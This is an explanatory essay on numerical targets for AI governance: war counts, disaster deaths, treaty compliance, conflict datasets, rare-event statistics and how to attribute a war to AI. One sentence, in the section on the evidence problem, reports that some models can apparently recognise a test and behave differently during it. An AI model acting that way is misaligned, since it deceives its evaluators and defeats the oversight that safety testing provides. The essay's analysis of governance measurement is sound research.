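# Measurable targets for AI governance: wars caused by AI, disaster deaths and treaty compliance

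## What is a measurable target, and does AI governance have any?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary promises through which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is less than ten years old. The European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places binding duties on those who supply and use them, entered into force in August 2024. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of how American states make AI policy, cites a rise in the number of state AI laws from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024 (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026).

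Some people want to judge AI governance by results, with numerical targets fixed in advance, because laws are easy to count but their number doesn't show whether they have made anyone safer. Possible targets include no wars caused by AI, a halving of disaster deaths, and more than 90 per cent compliance with treaties. No government or international body appears to have adopted any of these figures for AI. They are still good test cases, because counting wars, disaster deaths and treaty violations poses very different problems.

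### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and proxies

Suppose a state uses an AI system to screen claims for welfare benefits, and its legislature decides to govern that system. The money and staff that go to an oversight office are inputs. The law, the notices claimants receive and the audits the office completes are outputs. The outcome is the change in the world the legislature wanted, such as fewer eligible people losing their benefits by mistake.

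Nobody can read that outcome directly from the files, because a wrongly rejected claim looks much like a rightly rejected one. The office might instead count the rejections that a tribunal reverses on appeal. This count is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard, slow or impossible to measure directly. It works only if people appeal. If claimants never learn that AI played a part, or have no right to challenge the decision, reversals fall towards zero and the office appears to perform well however many claims it wrongly rejects. Gaikwad and colleagues found that agencies in North Carolina have a duty to notify people whom AI may affect, but those people gain no enforceable right, and the AI-specific routes for challenge and correction remain advisory.

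An indicator is a quantity that someone counts to show how an outcome stands. A target adds four things to an indicator: a required level, a baseline (the earlier period or level for comparison), a deadline, and a body that does the counting. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same list of requirements for a measurable policy: a stated objective, a baseline, an indicator, a reporting period and a body to collect or publish the result. For the imaginary state, a complete target might be that by the end of 2028 tribunals reverse no more than 2 per cent of AI-assisted rejections, down from 5 per cent in 2025, as counted by the state auditor. This is still a target for a proxy, with the weakness just described, but anyone can check whether the state has met it.

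### What the three candidates lack

Set against that list, the three candidates are little more than required levels.

| Part of a target | No wars caused by AI | Disaster deaths cut by half | More than 90 per cent compliance with treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Partial: no definition of "war" or "caused by" | Partial: no list of disasters, and no choice between a total and a rate per head | Partial: no choice of treaties, or between obligations, parties and inspected cases |
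| Required level | Zero | Half the baseline | Above 90 per cent |
| Baseline | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Deadline | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Counting body | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The same gap causes a different problem in each column because the candidates are different kinds of target. Halving disaster deaths is a reduction target. It requires that D₁ be no more than 0.5 × D₀, where D₀ is deaths in the baseline period and D₁ is deaths in the period under test. Without D₀, it sets no limit. The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Halving deaths is easy if the baseline is a year with a catastrophic earthquake, but may be impossible if it is a quiet year.

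A zero target needs no baseline to show failure, since a single war is enough. But a baseline is needed to judge credit, because if the count was already zero, another zero is weak evidence that anyone achieved anything. Partial progress also counts as failure, so a fall from ten wars to one would miss the target just as a rise from one to ten would. If a zero target has no deadline, it can never be met, because a war on any later day would break it.

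The compliance figure is a threshold target, so changes that don't cross the threshold don't count. The result depends on what the denominator counts. If it counts individual obligations, a government that keeps 91 out of 100 passes, even if the nine it breaks are the most important.

### What AI governance documents contain

The available evidence suggests that official documents mostly do not attempt to set targets. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. Eight came from the European Union and the rest from the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six by hand and found 75 distinct concepts. The team then ran a topic model, software that groups passages of similar meaning, on all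 13. Merging the two sets of results gave 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes of "AI success".

The ten themes cover technical features and qualities such as transparency and robustness, areas of use and benefit, risks, and several layers of governance mechanisms and principles. None is a quantity with a deadline. The documents from outside the EU raise peace, climate and sustainable development as concerns, but attach no level to them. Golpayegani and colleagues were looking for themes, not targets, and their method of clustering passages could easily miss a single figure in an annex. But their own diagnosis also suggests that measurable targets are lacking. They see a persistent gap between high-level values and putting them into practice, and recommend turning ethical principles into technical standards, benchmarks and methods of measurement.

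Prabhakar and colleagues address the question more directly. Their framework covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union as a comparator. An evaluator collects a country's official AI instruments as of a cutoff date and scores them from 1 to 5 on many items, citing the provision behind each score. On the "quantifiable objectives" item, a policy with none scores 1, a policy with some scores 3, and a policy whose key objectives are all clearly defined and quantifiable scores 5.

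The item on quantifiable objectives makes up only 1/90 of the total score (1/5 × 1/6 × 1/3). Each of the five categories counts for a fifth, measurability is one of six criteria in its category, and quantifiable objectives are one of three items under measurability. A country that went from no quantified objectives to the top mark would gain 4/90, or about 0.04 of a point on a five-point scale.

No country has a published score on this item yet. Prabhakar and colleagues leave full scoring to later work and illustrate the method with a different item, legal force, on which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each earn a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. It is therefore still unclear how many of the eight jurisdictions have set themselves numerical targets. Even a full set of scores would show only what governments have put in writing. The framework assesses design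 and readiness, and Prabhakar and colleagues state explicitly that a high score is not evidence of enforcement or improved safety.

Other attempts to measure AI governance also mostly measure outputs. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) identified 376 government frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil-society initiatives across 135 countries. It also recorded documented cases of governments using AI in ways that carry unacceptable risk, which is closer to measuring harm but still counts uses rather than injuries. The OECD's index of national AI policy combines policy actions with what *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) calls observable ecosystem outputs. Xavier also reports the OECD's warning that comparable data are scarce. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) rates proposals for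 relevance and alignment with chosen attributes and expressly excludes effectiveness.

This is defensible when a policy is new, because its effects do not exist yet. Gaikwad and colleagues, who read 49 documents from 19 states, distinguish between whether a document recognises a harm, whether anyone tracks it, and whether an affected person can complain and get a correction. They judge policy by the last of these, in effect using it as a proxy for outcomes, because it is visible before any outcome data arrive.

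The vocabulary of AI summits blurs the difference between outputs and outcomes. In a May 2026 brief for the South Centre, a policy body for developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish list the "key outcomes" of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi as a declaration with 92 signatory countries, a charter, sets of guiding principles, some proposed networks and platforms, and two playbooks. All of these are outputs. Participants are to report their own progress on the commitments that AI companies made at the summit.

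### The evidence problem

The fullest official account of why outcomes are missing comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts that the UN General Assembly established to assess the evidence on AI. Its preliminary report of July 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either make large decisions now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and find that it is too late to act.

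It is hard to measure what AI governance has changed, partly because the technology itself is hard to measure. Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and they largely design the safety tests themselves. A model may have memorised the published answers to a test. Many tests have become too easy to separate a good model from a better one, and some models can apparently recognise a test and behave differently during it.

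The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding law to company codes, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. The Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective governance instruments are, and it plans a separate brief on the subject.

The Panel's report also describes a first step towards a remedy: monitoring after release, which would draw on usage data, user reports and incident records. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases, and suppliers of high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. These records are probably the closest thing AI governance has to outcome data, but a rise in reports can mean more harm or merely more reporting. Xavier similarly treats incidents in the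 news as an early warning, not a complete measure of harm.

The General Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain. The only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI therefore cannot assess military AI, where most of the evidence for the first candidate target, wars caused by AI, would have to come from.

The most ambitious plan outside government comes from Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit with more than 150 partner organisations. Its policy committee had already asked, in *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, for AI summits to have measurable outcomes and track earlier commitments. On 6 July 2026 the nonprofit announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their actions, progress and impact, and an annual independent report that will assess the record. Public access should begin in spring 2027. Its chief executive,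 Rebecca Finlay, said of the field, "What it lacks is proof." The plan could supply some, particularly if the promised framework does cover effects on jobs and well-being. But the evidence will come from organisations' accounts of their own work, and the announcement contains no indicator, baseline or required level.

### The nearest real relatives

Each candidate target resembles an existing proposal or agreement. For the war target, Elias Carayannis and John Draper (2022), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, proposed a treaty against war itself, to limit the danger of wars that a militarised superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might enable or direct. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on cooperation in AI governance, makes the narrower claim that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, because once one country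 starts, every other country has a reason to follow. The disaster target resembles the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement under which governments aim to lower the world's disaster death rate by 2030.

The treaty compliance target is the oddest of the three because AI has barely any treaty law to comply with. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature in September 2024, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026. The closest existing figure concerns compliance with domestic rules, and comes from a review of public records cited by Gaikwad and colleagues. Researchers could verify US agencies' implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

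### For and against a number

The best argument for numerical targets is that it is hard to show that a government has broken a vague promise. Nobody can prove a failure to deliver "trustworthy AI", especially when, as Golpayegani and colleagues observe, different institutions use the same phrase for different values. A legislature or a journalist can hold an official to a number that has a deadline and is counted by someone outside the government. Setting a number also requires choosing what the effort is for, which matters because AI governance has 40-odd kinds of instrument and no agreed way to rank them.

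The strongest argument for a measurable target may be that it allows comparison over time. In 2020, for example, the US government required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice to affected people, a right to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped notice and opt-out but kept the rest. The surviving record is mainly the list of systems. If someone had counted wrongful decisions in the same way throughout, the counts could be compared before and after each policy change, although this would not prove what caused any difference.

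But people can count only what leaves evidence. Prabhakar and colleagues concede that their rubric favours what governments write down, so it may underrate an agency that works well without published rules. A target has the same bias, and rewarding officials for meeting it gives them a reason to improve the number rather than what it is meant to measure. Setting a target early is also risky, because the technology may change so much that the indicator no longer measures the harm. Xavier would prefer controls that tighten automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear, with regular review of the rules. These triggers also rely on indicators, but the indicators are used to determine when officials should act rather than how well they have done.

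The most serious objection to these three candidates is about causes. Wars and disaster deaths have many causes, and AI governance is at most a small one. An AI regulator could do everything right and still miss the disaster target because of one earthquake, or do nothing and meet it because few disasters happened. Targets that a regulator controls more directly, such as completed audits, avoid this problem, but they measure the regulator's output, and harm can continue even when every audit is completed.

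One proposed solution is to use several measures at once. *Computable Gap Assessment*, a 2026 study of AI governance in children's centres, sets out a scheme that gives every requirement at least one measure of process, one of outcome and one of remediation, each with a data source, a sampling frequency and a baseline. A children's service might track the share of systems with a child-rights assessment, the rate of adverse events, and the share of errors that staff correct. It is harder to look good on all three than on one. But a law with fifty requirements would need at least 150 measures, which loses most of the focus that makes a single number attractive.

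## What counts as a war, and what would years without one prove?

The first gap in the war target is a definition of war. It is the easiest to fill, because political scientists have counted wars for decades. Two projects supply most of the numbers. The Correlates of War project, whose founders J. David Singer and Melvin Small published their first classification of wars in 1972, covers wars since 1816. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, covers conflicts since 1946 and issues new figures every year. Their definitions differ enough that an event can be a war in one dataset and absent from the other.

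### Two definitions

UCDP's basic unit is the state-based armed conflict. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) sets out four conditions for one. There must be two parties, at least one of them the government of a state. They must use armed force against each other. They must have stated incompatible positions about government or territory, such as who should rule a country or whether a region may secede. The fighting must cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. If it causes at least 1,000, UCDP classes the conflict as a war for that year.

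The stated dispute helps UCDP tell apart conflicts in the same country. But Pettersson warns that it covers only what the parties are fighting over, or claim to be, not why they are fighting. UCDP's coding therefore cannot show whether AI caused a war.

Because UCDP counts deaths by calendar year, thirty deaths between November and February don't count as a conflict if neither year reaches 25, although thirty between June and September would. Similarly, if a war kills 900 people before New Year and 900 after it, neither year reaches the higher threshold, and UCDP records two years of "minor" conflict and no war. The 25-death threshold also applies separately to each pair of opponents, so if a government fights two rebel groups and 20 people die in each fight, UCDP records no conflict.

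The Correlates of War project uses a single threshold for counting a conflict as a war. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. The twelve months start on the first day of the war, so they can span two calendar years. The definition does not require the parties to have stated a dispute.

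The two projects also count different deaths. Correlates of War counts only military personnel, but includes those who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone. UCDP includes civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment, but leaves out deaths from disease and hunger. A bombing campaign that kills 600 soldiers and 600 civilians in one year can therefore be a war for UCDP but not for Correlates of War.

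### The count for 2025

UCDP recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its series began, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*. Thirteen of them were wars, the most since 1992. Eight were conflicts between states, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023.

*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists the eight. Russia fought Ukraine, India fought Pakistan, Pakistan fought Afghanistan, and Thailand fought Cambodia. Israel fought Iran, Syria and Yemen in separate conflicts. In the last, the United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthis in the Red Sea. Most countries do not recognise the Houthis, a rebel movement, as a government, but UCDP presumably counts this as a conflict between states because it treats whoever controls the capital as the government.

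About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025. Of these deaths, about 153,000 were battle-related deaths in state-based conflicts. About 76,500 people died in "one-sided violence", in which a government or an organised group deliberately kills civilians, and about 14,500 died in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) publishes a yearly overview of the same data. Its web page for the overview, Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026), gives more than 255,000 deaths, but the executive summary and PRIO's press release give about 245,000, which is UCDP's total rounded. PRIO doesn't explain the higher figure. It is probably a slip or a number from an earlier draft, since the three subtotals Rustad reports add up to about 244,000.

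More importantly, PRIO's summary and press release both describe all 245,000 deaths as battle-related, although only about 153,000 occurred in state-based conflicts and most of the rest were civilians killed in massacres. If a government promised to halve battle deaths in state-based conflicts and used 245,000 as its baseline, it could meet its target by cutting them by only a fifth, from about 153,000 to just under 122,500.

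Baseline figures also change after publication. *Organized violence 1989–2024* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) put deaths in 2024 at almost 160,000. A year later UCDP's figure for 2024 was 187,000, about 17 per cent higher. UCDP revises its data every year as new information arrives. *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) explains that UCDP publishes low, best and high estimates because reports from war zones are so uncertain. A target that uses these data would need to specify the dataset version as well as the year.

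### Three awkward cases

Neither definition was written with AI in mind, and three hypothetical events show how badly they can fit.

| Event | UCDP | Correlates of War |
|---|---|---|
| Two states exchange missiles after a false alarm, with no stated dispute | Not an armed conflict, however many die | A war if at least 1,000 military personnel die and the coders accept the combat as sustained |
| A cyberattack kills no one directly | Not counted | Not counted |
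| A clash between two armies kills 900 | A minor conflict if there is a stated dispute | Not counted |

The false alarm is the most worrying gap, because anyone who wants a target for wars caused by AI would surely want it to include a missile exchange set off by a faulty warning system. UCDP's coders could perhaps link the exchange to an older dispute, such as the one between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. If the two states had no such dispute, UCDP would not count the exchange as an armed conflict. It might record the deaths as one-sided violence if one state had deliberately targeted civilians, but it doesn't count one-sided violence as war.

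Correlates of War handles short conflicts better because Singer and Small set no minimum duration for sustained combat. They required sustained combat mainly to exclude massacres and campaigns in which troops die of disease without fighting. But the project does not count civilian deaths, so an exchange that destroyed a city and killed 900 soldiers would not qualify as a war.

Whether the cyberattack counts depends mainly on the word "directly". If an attack cuts the power to a hospital and patients die, UCDP would probably treat the deaths as indirect and leave them out. The boundary is not completely clear, because UCDP defines arms as any material means, including fire and water. An attack that opened a dam's gates and drowned a garrison might well qualify.

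Any threshold based on deaths is sensitive to the quality of medical care. A clash that kills 900 people could have killed more than 1,000 if the field hospitals had been worse. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that military medicine now saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, so datasets leave out some modern conflicts that would have been deadly enough to include a century ago. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel accept that this happens, at least in rich countries, but regard the saved lives as part of a real decline in war deaths.

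A count of wars also gives every war equal weight, however many people it kills. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, point out that one war with 500,000 deaths is clearly worse than ten with 5,000 each. They also found that small conflicts do not reliably stay small. In civil wars since 1946, yearly deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor.

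### What ten clean years would prove

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition, and ten years then pass without a war caused by AI. How much credit AI governance deserves depends on how many such wars would have happened without it.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses the Correlates of War data, which contain 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. This is one every 1.91 years, or about 0.52 a year. Nobody knows what share of future wars AI would cause, but if wars kept starting at this rate and AI caused one in ten, we would expect about 0.052 AI-caused wars a year, or one every 19 years.

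To get from a rate to a probability, statisticians often use the Poisson model. It assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate, so that a war is no more likely because the last one was long ago. Divide a decade into many short periods, each with a tiny chance of a war, and multiply together the chances of getting through each period without one. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches a simple formula:

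P(no wars in T years) = e^(−λT)

Here λ is the yearly rate and e is about 2.718. With λ at 0.052 and T at 10, the probability of a decade without a war is 59 per cent, even if governance has no effect. If governance halves that rate, the probability rises to 77 per cent.

Ten clean years are about 1.3 times as likely if governance halved the risk (77 per cent) as if it did nothing (59 per cent). Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should therefore move from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent confidence that governance halved the risk. Even governance that made such wars impossible would be hard to recognise, because a clean decade, though certain, would be only about 1.7 times as likely as if governance did nothing.

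Missing the target would also be weak evidence of poor governance. Even if officials did very well and halved the risk, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of at least one AI-caused war within the decade.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three" to estimate how long a clean record must last to show that the true rate of an event is below a given level. After n years without an event, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n a year. This upper limit is the rate λ at which a clean run of n years would have only a 5 per cent chance, so the Poisson formula gives e^(−λn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, or about 3.

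After ten years without a war caused by AI, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3 a year, nearly six times the assumed rate. The limit falls to the assumed rate only after about 57 years, three times the average wait of 19 years. Showing that the rate was below half the assumed one would take about 114 years. Even that would show only that the rate is low, and it might always have been low, because the one-in-ten share is a guess.

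That guess makes a large difference to the result:

| Assumed share of interstate wars that AI would cause | Chance of a clean decade if governance does nothing | Clean years needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the assumed one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 114 |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 57 |
| 1 in 4 | 27% | 23 |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 11 |

A decade without a war caused by AI would be impressive if AI would otherwise have caused half of all wars between states. The target is most useful when the danger is greatest, but nobody can tell from the absence of such wars alone how great the danger was.

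The Poisson model may also be too simple. Clauset found that the gaps between wars in his data were statistically indistinguishable from the model's predictions. But *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, which covers conflicts between states from 1816 to 2014, found that the gaps followed a power law, in which very long gaps are more common than under a constant rate. If that is right, a quiet decade is even weaker evidence of success. A constant rate is also unlikely for wars caused by AI, because the systems in use at the end of 57 years would have little in common with those at the start.

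### The dispute over the long peace

Researchers have had a larger version of this argument since the 1980s, about why there have been few very large wars between states since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986. Proposed explanations include the spread of democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations. But Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found that luck could also explain the pattern, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

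Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested the historical record of wars against a model from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who studied the statistics of war in the mid-20th century. Richardson's model assumes an unchanging risk of war, in which wars begin at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law, with the probability of a war with x deaths proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At this value, wars above a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. The average size does not converge as more wars are counted, because one enormous war can outweigh all the others, and long runs of smaller wars are normal even when the underlying risk has not changed.

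Clauset then simulated many alternative histories by keeping the real starting years of the 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record has 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, ten of which began in or after 1914, and only five from 1940 to 2003. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as those last 64 years.

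To find out when the long peace would become convincing, he extended the simulations beyond 2003 and extended the real record at its post-war pace of one large war every 12.8 years. He then looked for the year by which 95 per cent of the simulated histories would have had more large wars than the extended record. In the simplest version of the model, this took about 100 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the date would have come only a few decades sooner.

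Clauset's test shows that the data do not rule out an unchanged risk of war. With only 95 wars, they could hardly rule out anything but a dramatic change. The test therefore cannot support his statement in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) that, statistically speaking, efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war". In his own chapter, he is more careful, accepting that the risk may have fallen but arguing that the fall cannot have been very large.

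In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, one group of critics (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same 95 wars but asked when the distribution of battle deaths had most likely changed. They used wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. Their best estimate was 1950, but the date is quite uncertain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes an earlier analysis that pointed to 1965, and Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that 1945 was also possible.

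*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also found a change around 1950, along with others in the 1830s, around 1910 and in 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the world wars, so they could mark the start and end of an exceptionally violent period without showing that the world is now safer than it was in the 19th century.

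Spagat and colleagues object to the underlying data. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, Correlates of War includes a war between states only if Britain or France recognised the states involved, so its list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the 19th century look more peaceful than it was, and the period after 1950 look less unusual.

Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Each war had at least 500 battlefield deaths, and the parties did not have to be states. From 1800 to 1950 there were about 1.34 such wars a year. At that rate there would have been about 82 in the next 61 years, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

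This is strong evidence that conventional wars have become less frequent, but its strength depends on the period used for comparison. Against the rate for 1900 to 1950 alone, the probability is 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The evidence is ambiguous for the very largest wars. Spagat and colleagues calculate that their test would usually miss a 30 per cent fall in the rate of wars above the median size. Project Mars also includes civil wars, such as those in the United States, Russia and Spain. Clauset left civil wars out because they have different causes.

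Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust for population. Dividing battle deaths by world population makes the evidence for a decline much stronger. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) also focuses on the risk of death in battle and, according to Spagat and colleagues, puts the probability that this risk fell after 1947 at 66 per cent or more. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars themselves have not changed. Spagat and colleagues compare the measure to a homicide rate, which is useful alongside the number of murders. Their comparison seems right for judging how dangerous the world is for an average person, but the rate is less helpful for judging whether governments have become better at avoiding war.

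Both sides may be largely right. Conventional wars could have become rarer since 1950 while the chance that any given war becomes enormous stayed much the same. However, none of these datasets covers the recent rise in conflicts between states. Spagat and colleagues calculated that the decline in wars in the top quarter by size would no longer be statistically significant if four wars that large occurred in the 20 years after 2011. They judged that the war in Ukraine was almost certainly big enough to be one of them.

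A test of a target for wars caused by AI would rely on far fewer events than the 82 in Spagat and colleagues' test. The assumed rate of 0.052 a year implies about three such wars in 61 years. Only a count of zero over that period would be a statistically significant decline. If governance had halved the risk, the chance of seeing no such wars would be about one in five.

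## When could a war be said to have been caused by AI?

UCDP's data don't include why the parties are fighting, so anyone checking a target of no wars caused by AI would have to add each war's cause, using a rule for deciding it. That rule is hard to write because "caused by AI" has at least four meanings, and the same war can fit one but not another.

### Four meanings of "caused by"

A near miss helps to separate them. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would consist of five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system's satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. The system was a conventional computer system, not AI in today's sense, but an AI system could fail the same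 way. Suppose Petrov had passed the alarm on as genuine and the Soviet leadership had fired back.

In other cases, AI only makes decisions faster. For example, two states might have a border dispute. After a deadly skirmish, AI planning tools let one of them retaliate in three hours instead of three days, before any mediator can step in, and the retaliation leads to war.

| Meaning | Test | War after the 1983 alarm | War that AI speeds up |
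|---|---|---|---|
| AI was necessary | Without AI, the war would not have happened | Yes | Only if the extra time would have prevented it |
| AI was sufficient | Once the AI had acted, war would have followed whatever people did | No | No |
| AI contributed | AI was an essential part of some set of conditions that together were enough for war | Yes | Arguable, if a slower retaliation would also have led to war |
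| AI raised the probability | War was more likely with AI than without it | Yes | Yes, if mediators sometimes succeed |

The 1983 alarm was not sufficient for war, since no war followed. Hardly any cause of a war would be sufficient by itself. The main exception would be a system that could launch weapons on its own. A target that counted only sufficient causes would almost always be met, however dangerous AI became.

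The necessary-cause test is closer to how historians and lawyers usually reason, but an event can pass it without being the main cause. A war after the 1983 alarm would also have needed nuclear arsenals, the Cold War and the clouds that set off the alarm. The test can also miss causes. If an AI system and a human radar crew both wrongly reported an attack, and either report alone would have been enough to start a war, then by this test neither report caused it, because neither was necessary.

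The "contributed" test solves the backup problem, since each report completes a set of conditions that is enough for war. But modern armies use AI for translation, logistics, surveillance and targeting, so someone could easily argue that one of these uses contributed to almost any future war. The "raised the probability" test is broader still, because it describes a type of situation and can be met even when AI had nothing to do with the particular war that broke out.

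The necessary-cause test is probably the best of the four for a target, because it comes closest to what people mean when they say a war should not have happened. However, it requires judging what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

### The probability of causation

Because of this, the honest answer for a single war is usually a probability. Epidemiologists, who face the same problem when a worker exposed to a chemical develops cancer, use the probability of causation. This is the chance that an event which followed an exposure would not have happened without it. If P₁ is the risk of war with AI and P₀ is the risk without it, then:

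probability of causation = 1 − P₀/P₁

Suppose AI raises the yearly risk of war between two countries from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. In 1,000 such years, we would expect 10 wars without AI and 15 with it. If the 10 would have happened anyway, AI caused five of the 15, or one in three. The formula gives the same result: 1 − 1.0/1.5 ≈ 0.33.

Each of the 15 wars is therefore twice as likely to have happened anyway as to be due to AI. A commission that looked only at these rates and asked whether AI was "more likely than not" the cause would answer no every time, even though AI had raised the risk of war by half. It could answer yes only if AI had more than doubled the risk. The extra wars would also be hard to detect in the totals, because the average would rise only from one war per century to 1.5.

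Climate scientists apply the same formula to single extreme events and call the result the "fraction of attributable risk". They run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the human contribution, then compare how often the event occurs. *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2016) applies the formula to the European heatwave of 2003. It uses estimates that the yearly chance of a summer above a chosen temperature was about 1 in 1,250 without human influence and 1 in 125 with it, which gives a probability of causation of 90 per cent.

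They also calculated a chance of less than 1 per cent that human influence was sufficient, meaning that it would have turned an ordinary summer into an extreme one. Human influence was therefore very probably necessary for the heatwave but almost certainly not sufficient. In the war example, the chance that AI would turn a peaceful year into a year of war is about 0.5 per cent.

The formula is much harder to use for wars. It assumes that the situations behind P₀ and P₁ differ only in AI, but governments that buy military AI may be the ones already preparing to fight. Climate scientists can largely avoid this problem by changing one thing in a model constrained by physics and long weather records. No similarly constrained model exists for relations between states, so any values of P₀ and P₁ for war would be guesses or expert judgements.

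### Wars that AI prevents

The formula also assumes that AI never prevents a war, which is doubtful. A better warning system might identify a false alarm that an older one would have missed, and better analysis of satellite images might reassure a government that its neighbour is not mobilising.

Suppose that in the same 1,000 years AI prevents four of the 10 wars that would otherwise have happened, and causes nine new ones. There are still 15 wars, so P₀ and P₁ are unchanged and the formula gives one in three. But AI has caused nine of the 15 wars, or 60 per cent, so each of the 15 passes the "more likely than not" test. The formula therefore gives only a minimum. With these values of P₀ and P₁, AI could have caused anywhere from a third to all of the wars.

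A target must therefore specify whether it is gross or net. A gross target counts the wars AI causes, which is nine in this example. A net target subtracts the wars AI prevents, leaving five. The same outcome can meet a net target and miss a gross one. If AI prevented eight of 10 wars and caused three others, the total would fall to five, a large net improvement, but a gross target of zero would be missed by three wars.

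"No wars caused by AI" is a gross target, because it counts the wars AI causes without subtracting the wars it prevents. The argument for a net target is that people want fewer wars, whatever the cause. The argument for a gross target is that preventing a war in one region does not excuse starting one in another, and that a net target would let governments and companies claim credit for preventing wars that nobody can show would have happened. A gross target can also, in principle, be tested one war at a time, whereas a net target can only be tested by comparing rates of war, which would take generations because wars are so rare.

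### How to investigate one war

Political scientists usually investigate the cause of a single event through a method called process tracing. An investigator sets out the steps by which a suspected cause would have produced the event, works out what evidence each step should have left, and checks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted these checks into four types of test, according to how much passing or failing each would prove.

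Suppose two states exchange missiles after an AI system reports an attack. The report can have caused the war only if it reached the leaders before they gave the order to fire. This is a "hoop" test. Failing it rules out the report as the cause, but passing it proves little, because the leaders may have already decided to fire. A recording of a leader ordering the launch because of the AI's report, when no other sensor showed an attack, would be a "smoking gun". It would be strong evidence that the report caused the war, but its absence would not rule this out, since someone may have destroyed the recording.

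Evidence that the leader generally trusted the system is only a "straw in the wind", which shifts the odds a little. The strongest evidence, called "doubly decisive", confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but it is rare. An order to fire if and only if the system reported an attack would come close.

These tests can move the probability for a particular war far from the average given by P₀ and P₁. In the example above, the odds that AI was necessary for a given war start at 1 to 2. If investigators find a recording that is ten times as likely to exist if AI was necessary as if it wasn't, the odds become 10 to 2, or a probability of 83 per cent. A failed hoop test would bring the probability close to zero.

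To determine whether AI caused a war, investigators would need access to the system's logs, the version of the software, the data it received, a record of what its users saw, and witnesses who could explain what they did with that information. Governments classify most of this, especially during a war.

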